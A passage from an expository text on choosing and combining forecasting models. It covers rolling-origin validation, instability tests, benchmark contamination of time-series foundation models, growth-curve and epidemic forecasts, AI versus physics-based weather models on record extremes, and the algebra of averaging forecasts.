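The other procedures differed little in how well they selected models. Random k-fold was almost as good as the rest, even though it often estimates a model's error poorly. Averaging each model's rank across folds, which limits the influence of one very bad fold, also made little difference.

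These results may not carry over to every choice of model. All the forecasts were for one step ahead, and Cerqueira and colleagues warn that the losses depend heavily on the pool of candidates. The test periods were also long, at least 150 days for the M4 series, so luck had less influence than it would in a one-week forecast window.

### Economic indicators in two periods

Economists often choose between forecasters that use different information, such as interest rates, share prices or the price of oil. In *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, Stock and Watson (2003) examined whether such indicators keep their predictive value. They used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 on up to 43 variables in each of seven rich countries. Each forecaster predicted either economic growth or inflation from past values of that series and one indicator. The benchmark was an autoregressive model, which used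 only the past values.

Stock and Watson used rolling-origin validation to compute the mean squared error separately for 1971–84 and 1985–99, then divided each by the benchmark's. A ratio below 1 means the indicator helped.

The table covers indicators based on asset prices, which here include interest rates and exchange rates. There were 211 combinations of indicator, country and target variable for growth and another 211 for inflation, all with forecasts four quarters ahead.

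| Better than the benchmark | Growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| In both periods | 10% | 6% |
| Only in 1971–84 | 21% | 18% |
| Only in 1985–99 | 16% | 29% |
| In neither | 53% | 46% |
| In both, if the periods were unrelated | 8% | 9% |

For growth, about a third of the forecasters that beat the benchmark in the first period did so again in the second, compared with just under a quarter of those that had failed. For inflation, about a quarter of the earlier winners beat the benchmark in the second period, compared with 39% of the earlier losers. Stock and Watson conclude that success in one period was nearly independent of success in the other.

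Many of the ratios were far below 1 in one period and far above it in the other. Useless indicators could produce the same table, because each would sometimes beat the benchmark by luck, but their ratios would stay close to 1 in both periods. A statistical test for changing coefficients also rejected stability in 71% of the growth equations and 78% of the inflation equations that used asset prices.

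The best-known reversal involves the term spread, the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates on debt. A negative spread is often taken as a sign that a recession is coming. When the spread was used to forecast US growth, its ratio was 0.48 in the first period and 2.51 in the second, so its forecasts went from much more accurate than the benchmark to much less accurate.

The term-spread forecasts lost their lead because the benchmark improved while their own accuracy barely changed. The benchmark's typical error fell from 3.19 percentage points to 1.31 as US growth became steadier. Multiplying these errors by the square roots of the two ratios gives typical errors for the term spread of about 2.2 points in the first period and 2.1 in the second.

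Statistical significance was no better a guide. In the full data, 44% of all indicators had a relation to growth that was significant at the 5% level, but only 12% beat the benchmark in both periods when forecasting two quarters ahead. Indicators with a significant relation were no more likely than others to do so.

Past winners look much worse in Stock and Watson's results than in those of Cerqueira and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. The 50 models all used the past values of the same series, so a wrong choice among the good ones added little error. The economic forecasters each relied on a different outside variable, whose relation to growth or inflation could change. The economic study also covered only two periods, split at 1985, close to a large drop in the volatility of the US economy.

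### The fluctuation test

An average error over a long record can hide a change in which model is more accurate. Suppose one model of daily bread sales has an error one loaf smaller than its rival's for 100 days, then one loaf larger for the next 100. Their average errors over the 200 days are equal, although the two models were not equally accurate on any single day.

Giacomini and Rossi (2007) designed the fluctuation test to detect such changes, in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*. It works as follows:

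1. For each date $j$, subtract the model's loss from the benchmark's. Call the difference $\Delta L_j$. It is positive if the model did better.
2. Add up the differences over a moving window of $m$ forecasts and scale the sum:
$$F_t=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt m}\sum_{j=t-m/2+1}^{t+m/2}\Delta L_j,$$
where $\hat\sigma$ measures how variable the differences are, allowing for correlation between neighbouring dates.
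3. Plot $F_t$ against time, with a boundary line above and below zero. The height of the lines depends on the ratio of $m$ to the total number of forecasts.
4. If the plot crosses a line anywhere, reject the hypothesis that the two forecasters were equally good at every date.

The boundaries have to be further from zero than in a single comparison, because a plot with many windows has many chances to cross them by luck. A long window (large $m$) can average away a brief change, while a very short one makes the test unreliable. In *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments*, Giacomini and Rossi (2008) add a second test, for a single abrupt reversal.

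In *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, Rossi (2019) uses the fluctuation test to compare two models of the pound-dollar exchange rate. One predicts the exchange rate from the difference between British and US interest rates. The other is a random walk, which predicts no change. In monthly data starting in 1973, their mean squared errors were almost the same, 0.0249 and 0.0245, and tests of the average found no significant difference. The fluctuation test shows that the interest-rate model was significantly better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

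Rossi finds similar episodes in forecasts of the extra return on shares over safe investments. Several economic predictors beat the historical average for a time and then stopped. One of them, based on corporate bond yields, beat it mainly in the 1950s and 1960s.

A forecaster's bias can also cancel out in the long run. The US Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were too low in the 1970s and generally too high in the following two decades. A standard test over the whole record found no sign of bias (p = 0.81), but a version that uses moving windows did detect bias.

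Rossi argues against replacing these tests with a check for changes in a model's coefficients, because such changes are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in relative accuracy. The coefficients may drift in a way that hurts both forecasters equally, or they may stay the same while a change in the size of the shocks alters relative accuracy.

The fluctuation test describes past performance, so a forecaster can't tell from a crossing in 1985 which model to use in 1990. Giacomini and Rossi also propose a sequential test that checks new results as they arrive. A forecaster can use it to detect that the leading model has changed, but only after the old leader has made some bad forecasts.

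### Rankings of neural networks

Researchers who develop neural networks for forecasting usually rank them on a small number of public datasets. In long-term forecasting, the usual horizons are 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, and the usual losses are mean squared error and mean absolute error. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) criticises this routine because researchers can optimise the benchmark score instead of using it to measure the quality of forecasts.

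Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) raised the objection in the title of their paper, *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*. For the published version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato et al. (2026) compared eight models on 14 datasets, training about 5,000 networks in the search for good settings. They found that slight changes to the experimental set-up or the error measure could overturn the impression that newly published models improved on older ones. They recommend reproducible searches for settings and statistical tests of the differences between models.

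*Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* reaches a similar conclusion. Researchers often treat some design choices as minor implementation details, and comparisons between models become inconsistent when those choices differ.

Part of the difficulty is that these rankings compare network designs rather than complete forecasters, which also include the method of fitting. A user who copies the winning design but fits it differently from its developers is using a different forecaster from the one that won.

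The lack of a consistent winner also has two possible explanations. Different models may really suit different datasets, in which case it is worth choosing a model for each one. Or the models may be about equally good, so that small details decide their ranking and the choice hardly matters, as with the ten similar models in the earlier example.

### Test data in the training set

Pretrained forecasting models such as Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai add another problem. Developers train each model once on a large collection of series from many fields, and users apply it to new series without refitting it. A benchmark score is a fair test of these models only if they haven't seen the benchmark data in training, but the training collections and the benchmarks come from the same public archives.

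Training and test data can overlap directly, if a test series was in the training data, or indirectly, if a closely related series was. A model trained on one city's temperatures for a given July has some information about the weather in a nearby town that month. This can improve its benchmark score without making it better at forecasting next July.

Estimates of the effect of pretraining contamination vary. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) review earlier work in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*. In one experiment, training a small model with rather than without correlated series from the same dates changed its error by about 12% on average. In another, the original Moirai did better than a version retrained without benchmark-related data on most of the affected datasets, especially at longer horizons. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series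 Foundation Models* (2025) described the size of indirect leakage in real pretrained models as largely unknown.

Yang and colleagues measured direct leakage in Chronos with daily rainfall records from US weather stations. They compared 299 stretches that they had matched day by day to the published training files with 300 stretches from other stations in the same network. Both groups covered 2010–2014, and each stretch had 512 days for the model to read and 64 to forecast. The loss was based on the probability the model gave to the actual values.

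If Chronos had benefited from seeing the first group of stations in training, its loss should have been lower on that group than on the second. For the version with 46 million parameters, it was 3.7% higher, or about 2.3% higher after adjusting for the amount of rain to predict. Allowing for random error, Yang and colleagues conclude that any advantage from seeing the data was below about 5.2% of the loss in all four versions they tested, or 5.7% if nearby stations are treated as related. These limits assume that no other difference between the two groups affects the loss.

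A second experiment suggests why the effect was small. The researchers inserted copies of some series into the training data of six pretrained models and continued the training. The 46-million-parameter version of Chronos needed about 20 exposures before it forecast a copied series measurably better than an unseen one. The number ranged from 8 to 80 across the models, except for Moirai, which showed no effect even after 320. In its original training, Chronos probably saw each day of the rainfall records about once.

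The limit applies to one kind of data and one family of models, and Yang and colleagues do not claim that leakage is harmless in general. Other researchers have found that even one copy of a test set in a language model's training data lowers the model's loss on that test set.

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* recommends test periods that begin after all the training data end. This compares models fairly, since all are tested on the same new data. But it can't show how much leakage helped a model on older data, because the new period may be easier or harder to forecast. Chronos could not have seen rainfall data from 2024 onwards, yet its loss was lower on those data than on the 2010–2014 data, by about twice the gap that Yang and colleagues were trying to measure.

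The rainfall data also show how a benchmark can fail to rank models at all. About 73% of the days were dry, so every version of Chronos gave a median forecast of zero on most days. On one standard measure of absolute error, the smallest version scored exactly the same as each larger one on at least 97% of the stretches.

### Choosing a model from the features of the series

Someone with many series can learn which kinds of model suit which kinds of series, and then choose a model for a new series without testing all of them on it. Kang, Hyndman and Li (2019) do this with artificial training data in *GRATIS*:

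1. Generate thousands of artificial yearly, quarterly and monthly series. Each comes from a random mixture of up to five autoregressive models.
2. Describe every series by its features, such as its length, the strength of its trend and seasonal pattern, and the correlation between neighbouring values.
3. Run nine standard forecasting methods on every series and record their errors on later values.
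4. Fit a regression that predicts each method's error from the features.
5. For a new series, compute the features and use the method with the lowest predicted error.

Kang and colleagues tested the procedure on real series from the M3 forecasting competition. The table shows the median error, scaled so that series in different units are comparable.

| | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
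| Best single method | 1.898 | 0.831 | 0.699 | 0.855 |
| Method chosen by features | 1.713 | 0.792 | 0.694 | 0.831 |
| Reduction in error | 9.7% | 4.7% | 0.7% | 2.8% |

The comparison is demanding because the best single method differs between the columns and nobody could have known it for certain in advance. The gain is still modest except for the yearly series. Using the predicted errors to average the nine forecasts instead of choosing one reduced the overall error further, to 0.807.

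Abdallah, Rossi and colleagues (Ryan Rossi, not the economist Barbara Rossi) use real series and many more candidates in *Evaluation-Free Time-Series Forecasting Model Selection via Meta-Learning*. Their system, AutoForecast, chooses among 322 models using more than 800 features. It also learns how the models' performance changes from one time window to the next. The data are 625 series from fields such as finance, energy and computing, and each window is only 16 values long.

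No model was best on more than 0.7% of the datasets, and the best model usually changed between windows of the same dataset. These shares are small partly because there were 322 models, each of which would be best about 0.3% of the time if all were equally good. Many of the models are also versions of the same algorithm with different settings. With so many similar models and such short windows, we should expect the best model to change often even if the process stays the same.

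On the 308 datasets with a single series, AutoForecast picked the best model 4.0% of the time. The past winner, meaning the model with the best average record on the training datasets, was the best 2.5% of the time. AutoForecast's choice was among the ten best models in 21% of cases, compared with 12% for the past winner and about 3% for a random pick. Its average squared error was 60% lower than the past winner's.

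The advantage is less clear on the 40 datasets that contain several series each. AutoForecast's average squared error was about a quarter of what the model with the best record produced, but AutoForecast picked the top model slightly less often, and the two did not differ significantly in a paired test. Most of the gain in the average may therefore come from a few datasets. AutoForecast was also not significantly better than an older method that uses features to combine models.

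AutoForecast's clearest benefit is speed. For datasets with one series, it chose a model in under two seconds, while running all the candidates took over a minute.

Both systems replace a long record for one series with data from many others. Both rely on the assumptions that series with similar features will favour similar models, and that a series' past features will still describe it in the forecast window. The first assumption can fail if the new series is unlike any in the training data, and the second fails, as it does for cross-validation, when a break occurs after the last observation.

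### What forecasters mean by "no free lunch"

Forecasters often cite the no-free-lunch theorem for the observation that no method is best on every series. Kang and colleagues introduce their work this way, and so do Abdallah and colleagues, who give the 0.7% figure as an example. The observation is a well-supported finding about real series, but the theorem does not prove it or depend on it.

Even if one forecaster were the best on every series that anyone ever records, all forecasters would still tie on average over all possible series. Among the eight three-day oatmeal histories, "repeat" loses to "switch" only on 101 and 010. If those two never occurred, "repeat" would never do worse than "switch" on a real history, but their average errors over all eight would still be equal.

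Putnam's argument is closer to forecasters' concerns because it shows that every computable forecaster fails on some series. But the series it constructs may never occur in practice. We need data to tell whether the best model differs among the series people want to forecast, and the data suggest that it does.

If real series were spread evenly over all possible series, their features would not help in choosing a method. GRATIS and AutoForecast gain accuracy from features, which is evidence that real series are not spread evenly.

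## Choosing among dynamical models

A dynamical model is a rule for how the state of something changes over time. The state is the information about the present that the rule uses, such as the number of infected people in a town, or the temperature, wind and pressure at every point of a grid around the globe. To make a forecast, a forecaster measures today's state and applies the rule repeatedly, getting the next state each time, until the end of the forecast window.

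Cross-validation scores a dynamical model, like any other forecaster, by its losses on past data. But two models can give nearly the same results for every state in the record and very different results for other states. Applying the models repeatedly can also turn a small difference into a large one. Models that agree on the past can therefore disagree about the forecast window even if the process never drifts.

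### Exponential and logistic growth

Suppose a baker grows yeast in a tub, starting with 1 gram. One model assumes that the yeast always grows in proportion to its amount $y$. With time $t$ in hours,

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=0.2\,y,\qquad y(t)=e^{0.2t}.$$

This is exponential growth. The other model assumes that growth slows down as the yeast approaches a ceiling $K$, where its food runs out:

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=0.2\,y\left(1-\frac yK\right),\qquad y(t)=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)e^{-0.2t}}.$$

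This is logistic growth. The table shows the grams of yeast under each model.

| Hours | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.72 | 2.71 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 7.39 | 7.34 | 7.38 |
| 15 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 20.0 |
| 25 | 148 | 129 | 146 |
| 40 | 2,981 | 749 | 2,297 |

The exponential curve is only about 2% above the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 after 15 hours, but four times as high after 40 hours. The choice of ceiling matters nearly as much as the choice between exponential and logistic growth.

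Suppose the baker weighs the yeast every hour for 15 hours, with a random error of about 5% each time, and picks the curve with the lower squared error on a logarithmic scale. Let $d_t$ be the gap between the exponential curve and the lower logistic curve at hour $t$ on that scale, and let $\sigma=0.05$ be the size of the errors. The baker picks the true curve unless the errors happen to point towards the other one by more than half the gap. The probability of picking the true curve is therefore

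$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t d_t^2}}{2\sigma}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.032}{0.1}\right)\approx0.62,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Scoring only the last five weighings also gives 62%.

This calculation assumes that the baker knows the starting amount and the growth rate. A baker who has to fit them could choose an exponential curve that starts at 1.004 grams, grows at a rate of 0.1988, and stays within half a percent of the logistic curve for all 15 hours. That curve predicts about 2,850 grams at hour 40, when the logistic curve is at 749. Having to fit both values lowers the chance of picking the right kind of growth to about 53%, and raising it to 95% would take nearly 500 independent weighings every hour.

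Waiting helps much more than weighing more often. If the baker knows the starting value and the rate, and weighs every hour up to hour 25, the baker picks the right curve 99% of the time. In the $\varepsilon+2\Delta$ bound for changing processes, $\Delta$ is large here because the wrong model's loss grows, even though the yeast follows the same rule throughout.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain that early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate and very little about the ceiling. After the steepest point of the curve, it is the other way round. They also give an example in which early data contain no information about the ceiling at all. Suppose growth follows

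$$\frac{dy}{dt}=\min\!\left(1,\;2-\frac{2y}{K}\right)y,$$

so that it is exactly exponential until $y$ reaches half the ceiling. Curves with different ceilings then coincide until one of them gets that far, and even infinitely many perfect measurements could not separate them. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to such data will still get an estimate of the ceiling, but it comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

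This can happen in practice if the first people to catch a disease or buy a product differ from the rest. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. The groups' immunity and incubation periods differed between the simulations, yet the case counts matched for 18 days before diverging.

### Growth curves for AI progress

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR fitted an exponential curve to the time horizons of leading models and found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 of these models. Its mean squared error was 27, compared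 with 340 for METR's exponential. The logistic curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which implied that progress was already slowing.

The comparison favoured the logistic curve, which has an extra parameter and which Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising the squared error used in the comparison. METR had fitted the logarithms of the time horizons, so its curve was not fitted to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this difference and call continued exponential growth plausible. They say they want to show how fragile such forecasts are rather than make a rigorous one.

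Progress did not slow. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The newer figures come from harder tasks, so the comparison is inexact. Still, the curve that fit past data much better gave the worse forecast, and even the exponential trend was probably too low.

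### An epidemic with two futures

The ceiling of an epidemic also depends on how people respond to it. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, using a model of COVID-19 in Spain. They started from the SIR model, which divides people into susceptible, infected and removed (recovered or dead), and added a fourth group for susceptible people in confinement.

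Four rates determine the forecast. Each infected person infects $\beta$ others a day if nobody is confined, and a fraction $\lambda$ of infected people recover or die each day. Susceptible people enter confinement at rate $q$ and leave it at rate $p$. The share of susceptible people outside confinement eventually settles at $p/(p+q)$, so as long as few people have been infected, the long-run growth rate of the epidemic is

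$$\frac{\beta p}{p+q}-\lambda.$$

If the epidemic's eventual growth rate under confinement is negative, confinement produces a peak. If it is positive, the epidemic slows for a while and then keeps growing exponentially at a lower rate. The curve of case counts bends downwards in both situations, so the bend is not evidence that a peak is coming.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to daily Spanish data up to 29 March 2020. They calculated how probable each combination of rates was, given the data, rather than finding only the best values. The model matched the past well, but its 95% range of forecasts included both a peak and continued exponential growth. Confinement produced a peak in 26% of the fitted versions.

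The actual peak came around 18 April. This doesn't show that 26% was too low, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the last observation used in the fit. Castro and colleagues suggest the closure may have helped bring the epidemic under control.

Better data would not have removed the uncertainty. The preprint version, Castro and colleagues' *Predictability* (2020), describes a test on noise-free artificial data generated with $\beta=0.425$, $\lambda=0.021$, $q=0.062$ and $p=0.007$. These values give a long-run growth rate of about 2.2% a day, so confinement produces no peak. The fit to the growing phase still produced a wide range of forecasts and gave a 3% chance that confinement would work.

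According to the formula, reducing the share of confined people who leave each day from 0.7% to 0.3% is enough to make the long-run growth rate slightly negative. After 18 days of confinement, about as long as the Spanish data covered, the number of infected people differs by only 6% between the two versions. It differs by a factor of two after 60 days and a factor of eight after 120 days, with one version falling and the other still rising.

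Other studies have also found that early data are a poor guide to the peak. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) explain theoretically why noisy observations from well before the peak do not determine the model's parameters. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) reports that the true size and timing of the peak become over 20 times more probable, on average, once the data reach the peak, when a forecast of it is of little use.

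Two outside experts commented on the preprint in Physics World's *Public should be informed of uncertainties in model predictions of COVID-19 spread*, and neither disputed the result. Samir Bhatt, who models infectious diseases at Imperial College London, said the unpredictability was not a new finding but was worth pointing out during the crisis. David Dowdy of Johns Hopkins University thought no COVID-19 model should make projections more than a few weeks ahead.

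Castro and colleagues varied the parameters of a single model, but the choice of model can also determine the forecast. They point out that a logistic curve always levels off, so it can't represent an epidemic that slows down without stopping. The same is true of a published SIR model in which people who enter quarantine never leave it. Both models would have forecast that Spain's epidemic would come under control, whatever the data.

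### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow exponentially on average, even if the model is perfect. A simple example is the rule

$$x_{t+1}=4x_t(1-x_t).$$

Starting from 0.300 gives 0.994 after three steps, and starting from 0.301 gives 0.996. After ten steps the values are 0.04 and 0.62. The error roughly doubles with each step, so a measurement a thousand times more accurate extends the useful forecast by only about ten steps.

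Chaos can also make the true model forecast worse than a crude one. In the long run, the values from this rule have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.125, so always predicting 0.5 gives an expected squared error of 0.125. Running the true rule from a slightly wrong start eventually produces an unrelated path, with an expected squared error of 0.25. Cross-validation on long-range forecasts would therefore select the constant 0.5, which is the right choice for those forecasts under squared error but would be the wrong one for predicting the next step.

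Weather forecasters deal with chaos by running a model many times from slightly different starting states. As the runs in this ensemble diverge, their average moves towards the long-run mean, and their spread shows how uncertain the forecast is. Castro and colleagues recommend similar probabilistic forecasts for epidemics, which are not chaotic but also amplify small differences.

### States the data never visited

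A model can also fail because the system enters a state that it never visited in the past. Consider two rules for how a quantity $x$ changes:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x-x^3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{dx}{dt}=\begin{cases}x-x^3 & \text{if } x\ge0,\\ x & \text{if } x<0.\end{cases}$$

If $x$ starts above zero, it stays above zero and settles at 1 under both rules. No amount of such data can distinguish the rules. But if something pushes $x$ down to −0.5, it settles at −1 under the first rule and decreases without bound under the second, reaching about −74 after five units of time.

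Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, for models that learn a system's rule from its time series. From some new starting points, the system settles into behaviour already in the data, as it does from any start above zero in the example. Existing methods may handle these. Other starting points lead to behaviour the data never showed, and Göring and colleagues prove that general-purpose neural networks will usually fail there unless the networks have suitable structure built in.

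Göring and colleagues also criticise the usual tests. Most researchers use artificial systems that have only one kind of long-run behaviour, or test a model only within the behaviour it was trained on. A model can do very well on such a test without having learned the rule for the other possible states. Göring and colleagues argue that a sound scientific theory should cover those states too.

Pretrained models use data from other systems. Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True zero-shot inference of dynamical systems preserving long-term statistics*, trained a model on many simulated systems and then had it continue a stretch of data from a new system without refitting. They wanted the model to reproduce long-run statistics, such as how often the system visits each state, because chaos makes exact values impossible to predict far ahead.

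Such a model could favour the first of the two rules above if most of its training systems follow a single smooth formula. As with GRATIS, this helps only if the new system resembles the training systems. Researchers are still studying unseen behaviour, as in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026).

### Weather models on ordinary days and record days

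Weather forecasting offers a large test of whether the model with the best average score also does best in unusual conditions. Physics-based models use equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how the atmosphere changes. AI weather models learn these changes from decades of past weather. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model.

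In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. Counting each grid cell and time separately, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land in 2020.

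Over all days, GraphCast and Fuxi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models had lower wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the lowest errors at almost all lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The results for 2018 were similar.

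Scoring forecasts only on days with records rewards someone who predicts record heat every day, a flaw known as the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases in which both had forecast a record. HRES still did better, though there were far fewer such cases.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that the comparison was unfair for another reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 40 °C tomorrow and a 90% chance of 30 °C. An AI model trained to minimise squared error predicts the mean, 31 °C, while HRES is a single run and will sometimes predict 40 °C.

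This explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but not why their errors were larger when records occurred. On days that reach 40 °C, the mean forecast has a squared error of 81. A single run based on the same information predicts 30 °C nine times out of ten and 40 °C otherwise, so its squared error averages 90. HRES must therefore have some other advantage on those days, such as better information or a tendency to run warm. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the average of ECMWF's own ensemble in more than 80% of record cases. A typical ensemble member would be above that average about half the time.

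Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They tested two AI models that produce many possible forecasts, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 runs, using temperatures on land in 2022. They also tested the physics-based ensemble with a statistical correction learned from its errors in 2018 and 2019. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of record heat and the outcome (1 for a record and 0 otherwise).

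| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every run in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| The same, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The Brier score is the better evidence because it covers all days and so penalises false alarms. The last column covers only days with records and shows the range across forecasts made half a day to five days ahead.

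The ranking also depends on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. The main comparison used ECMWF's estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. That dataset contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The AI models did better again when the forecasts were scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 by 10% and WeatherGen by 7%.

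Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic AI models to forecast record-breaking weather poorly too, because these models learn from the same historical data. They were probably wrong about heat in 2022. But Wessel and colleagues studied only one year and one variable, and they say their results don't rule out problems with extrapolation. They did not test cold or wind records, so Zhang and colleagues' results for those still hold for single forecasts.

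In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the model with the best average score usually did worse than another model on record-breaking events, while in Wessel and colleagues' comparison, the model with the best average score also did best on those events. A high average score was not enough to predict how well a model would forecast record-breaking events, because they are too rare to affect the average much.

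### What can choose where past fit cannot

A conservation law can rule out a model without any past data. Yeast can't weigh more than the material that goes into it. If the tub contains 2,000 grams of food and water, the exponential forecast of 2,981 grams at hour 40 is impossible, however well the exponential fits the first 15 hours. But the law doesn't determine where growth levels off, which could be at 1,000 grams or 1,900. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, but it may infect far fewer.

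Measuring a parameter separately can narrow the choice further. If the baker knows from other batches that this amount of food yields 1,000 grams of yeast, he or she can set the ceiling at that value. For Spain, Castro and colleagues suggest that mobile-phone locations could show how well people follow confinement rules, which would help determine $p$. But they warn that a directly measured rate is not always the right value for the model. Every simple epidemic model leaves things out, and its fitted rates partly compensate for what is missing.

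Sandberg and colleagues tested how much knowing the growth rate of a logistic curve helps in estimating its ceiling. They simulated a curve with a ceiling of 1, took five noisy readings before its steepest point, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. But the estimates varied more when the rate was known (a standard deviation of 0.19 instead of 0.14), so the typical error in a single trial was about the same. Their prior for the ceiling was also uniform between 0 and 2, so its mean was the true value. The test is therefore weak evidence that knowing the growth rate helps.

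An experiment can put the system into a state that isn't in the record. Instead of waiting, the baker could put 500 grams of yeast into a fresh tub. Five hours later there would be 1,359 grams under exponential growth and 731 under logistic growth with a ceiling of 1,000, a difference much larger than a 5% error. Sandberg and colleagues cite a similar case from bioreactors, where researchers needed several batches with different starting conditions to determine the parameters of a growth model.

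Nobody can run such experiments on the weather, but data from other places can serve the same purpose. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because similar storms had occurred in other regions. They also cite a study in which the AI model FourCastNet became much better at forecasting tropical cyclones when its training data included them. Physics-based simulations could supply extreme events that have never happened anywhere, provided the simulated events are realistic.

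A well-tested mechanism combines evidence of all these kinds. Manrubia, in *The Uncertain Future in How a Virus Spreads*, contrasts epidemics with the undisputed forecast of a total solar eclipse on 26 April 3000. Astronomers trust this forecast because the law of gravity has passed tests on many other bodies, the positions and speeds of the Earth and Moon are known very accurately, and errors in them grow slowly over a thousand years. A curve fitted to the dates of past eclipses would have only those dates to support it. Relying on the law still means assuming it will continue to hold, but far more evidence supports that assumption than one series can provide.

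### When a known mechanism misleads

A model based on a real mechanism can still forecast badly. Oil is finite, so production must eventually peak, and production in individual regions has often followed a bell-shaped curve. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used this reasoning to predict a global peak between 1985 and 2000. Many others have since predicted an imminent peak, but Sandberg and colleagues found in 2021 that global production had kept rising. The mechanism implies a peak, but its date depends on how much oil producers can extract at a price buyers will pay, which we can't infer from past production.

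Forecasters made similar mistakes with COVID-19. Sandberg and colleagues describe a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that used a logistic model to predict a peak in late October and about 14 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many infections. An epidemic can infect only a limited number of people, as the model assumed, but the model could not represent second and third waves.

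Ge and colleagues also proposed a mechanism for AI progress. They treated a model's time horizon as the product of its basic abilities and its ability to reason step by step, each following its own logistic curve. The fitted curves were steepest in November 2024 and June 2026, so progress would slow after that unless another breakthrough provided a new source of growth. They were right to state this condition, and the data could not rule out such a breakthrough.

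Even a correct mechanism needs approximations before a computer can use it. Physics-based weather models have long had trouble with still nights, when cold air settles near the ground. In Wessel and colleagues' comparison, heat records occurred about 1.5 times as often as ECMWF's ensemble predicted three days ahead. A simple correction based on past errors improved the ensemble's scores, though the corrected forecasts predicted records too often. So checking a model against past data can also reveal flaws when the model is based on known physics, at least for conditions that resemble the past. Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and AI models in parallel, which also lets forecasters combine the forecasts instead of choosing between them.

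## Guarantees from combining models instead of picking one

A baker who can't tell which model will be more accurate next week can average their forecasts instead of choosing one. In the bakery example, the last-value rule predicted 28 loaves for day seven and the mean of past sales predicted 23, so the average forecast is 25.5. If the bakery sells 26 loaves, the average forecast is closer than either model's. If it sells 30, the average forecast is closer than the mean of past sales but not as close as the last-value rule.

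### The squared error of an average

Let $f_1,\dots,f_m$ be the forecasts of $m$ models, $w_1,\dots,w_m$ weights that add up to 1, and $\bar f=\sum_i w_i f_i$ the weighted average. For any outcome $y$,

$$(y-\bar f)^2=\sum_i w_i\,(y-f_i)^2-\sum_i w_i\,(f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

This follows from writing $y-f_i$ as $(y-\bar f)-(f_i-\bar f)$, squaring it and taking the weighted average. The cross term vanishes because the deviations $f_i-\bar f$ average to zero.

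If the bakery sells 30 loaves, the two models have squared errors of 4 and 49, which average 26.5. Each forecast is 2.5 loaves from the average forecast, so the last term is 6.25. The squared error of the average forecast is therefore 20.25.

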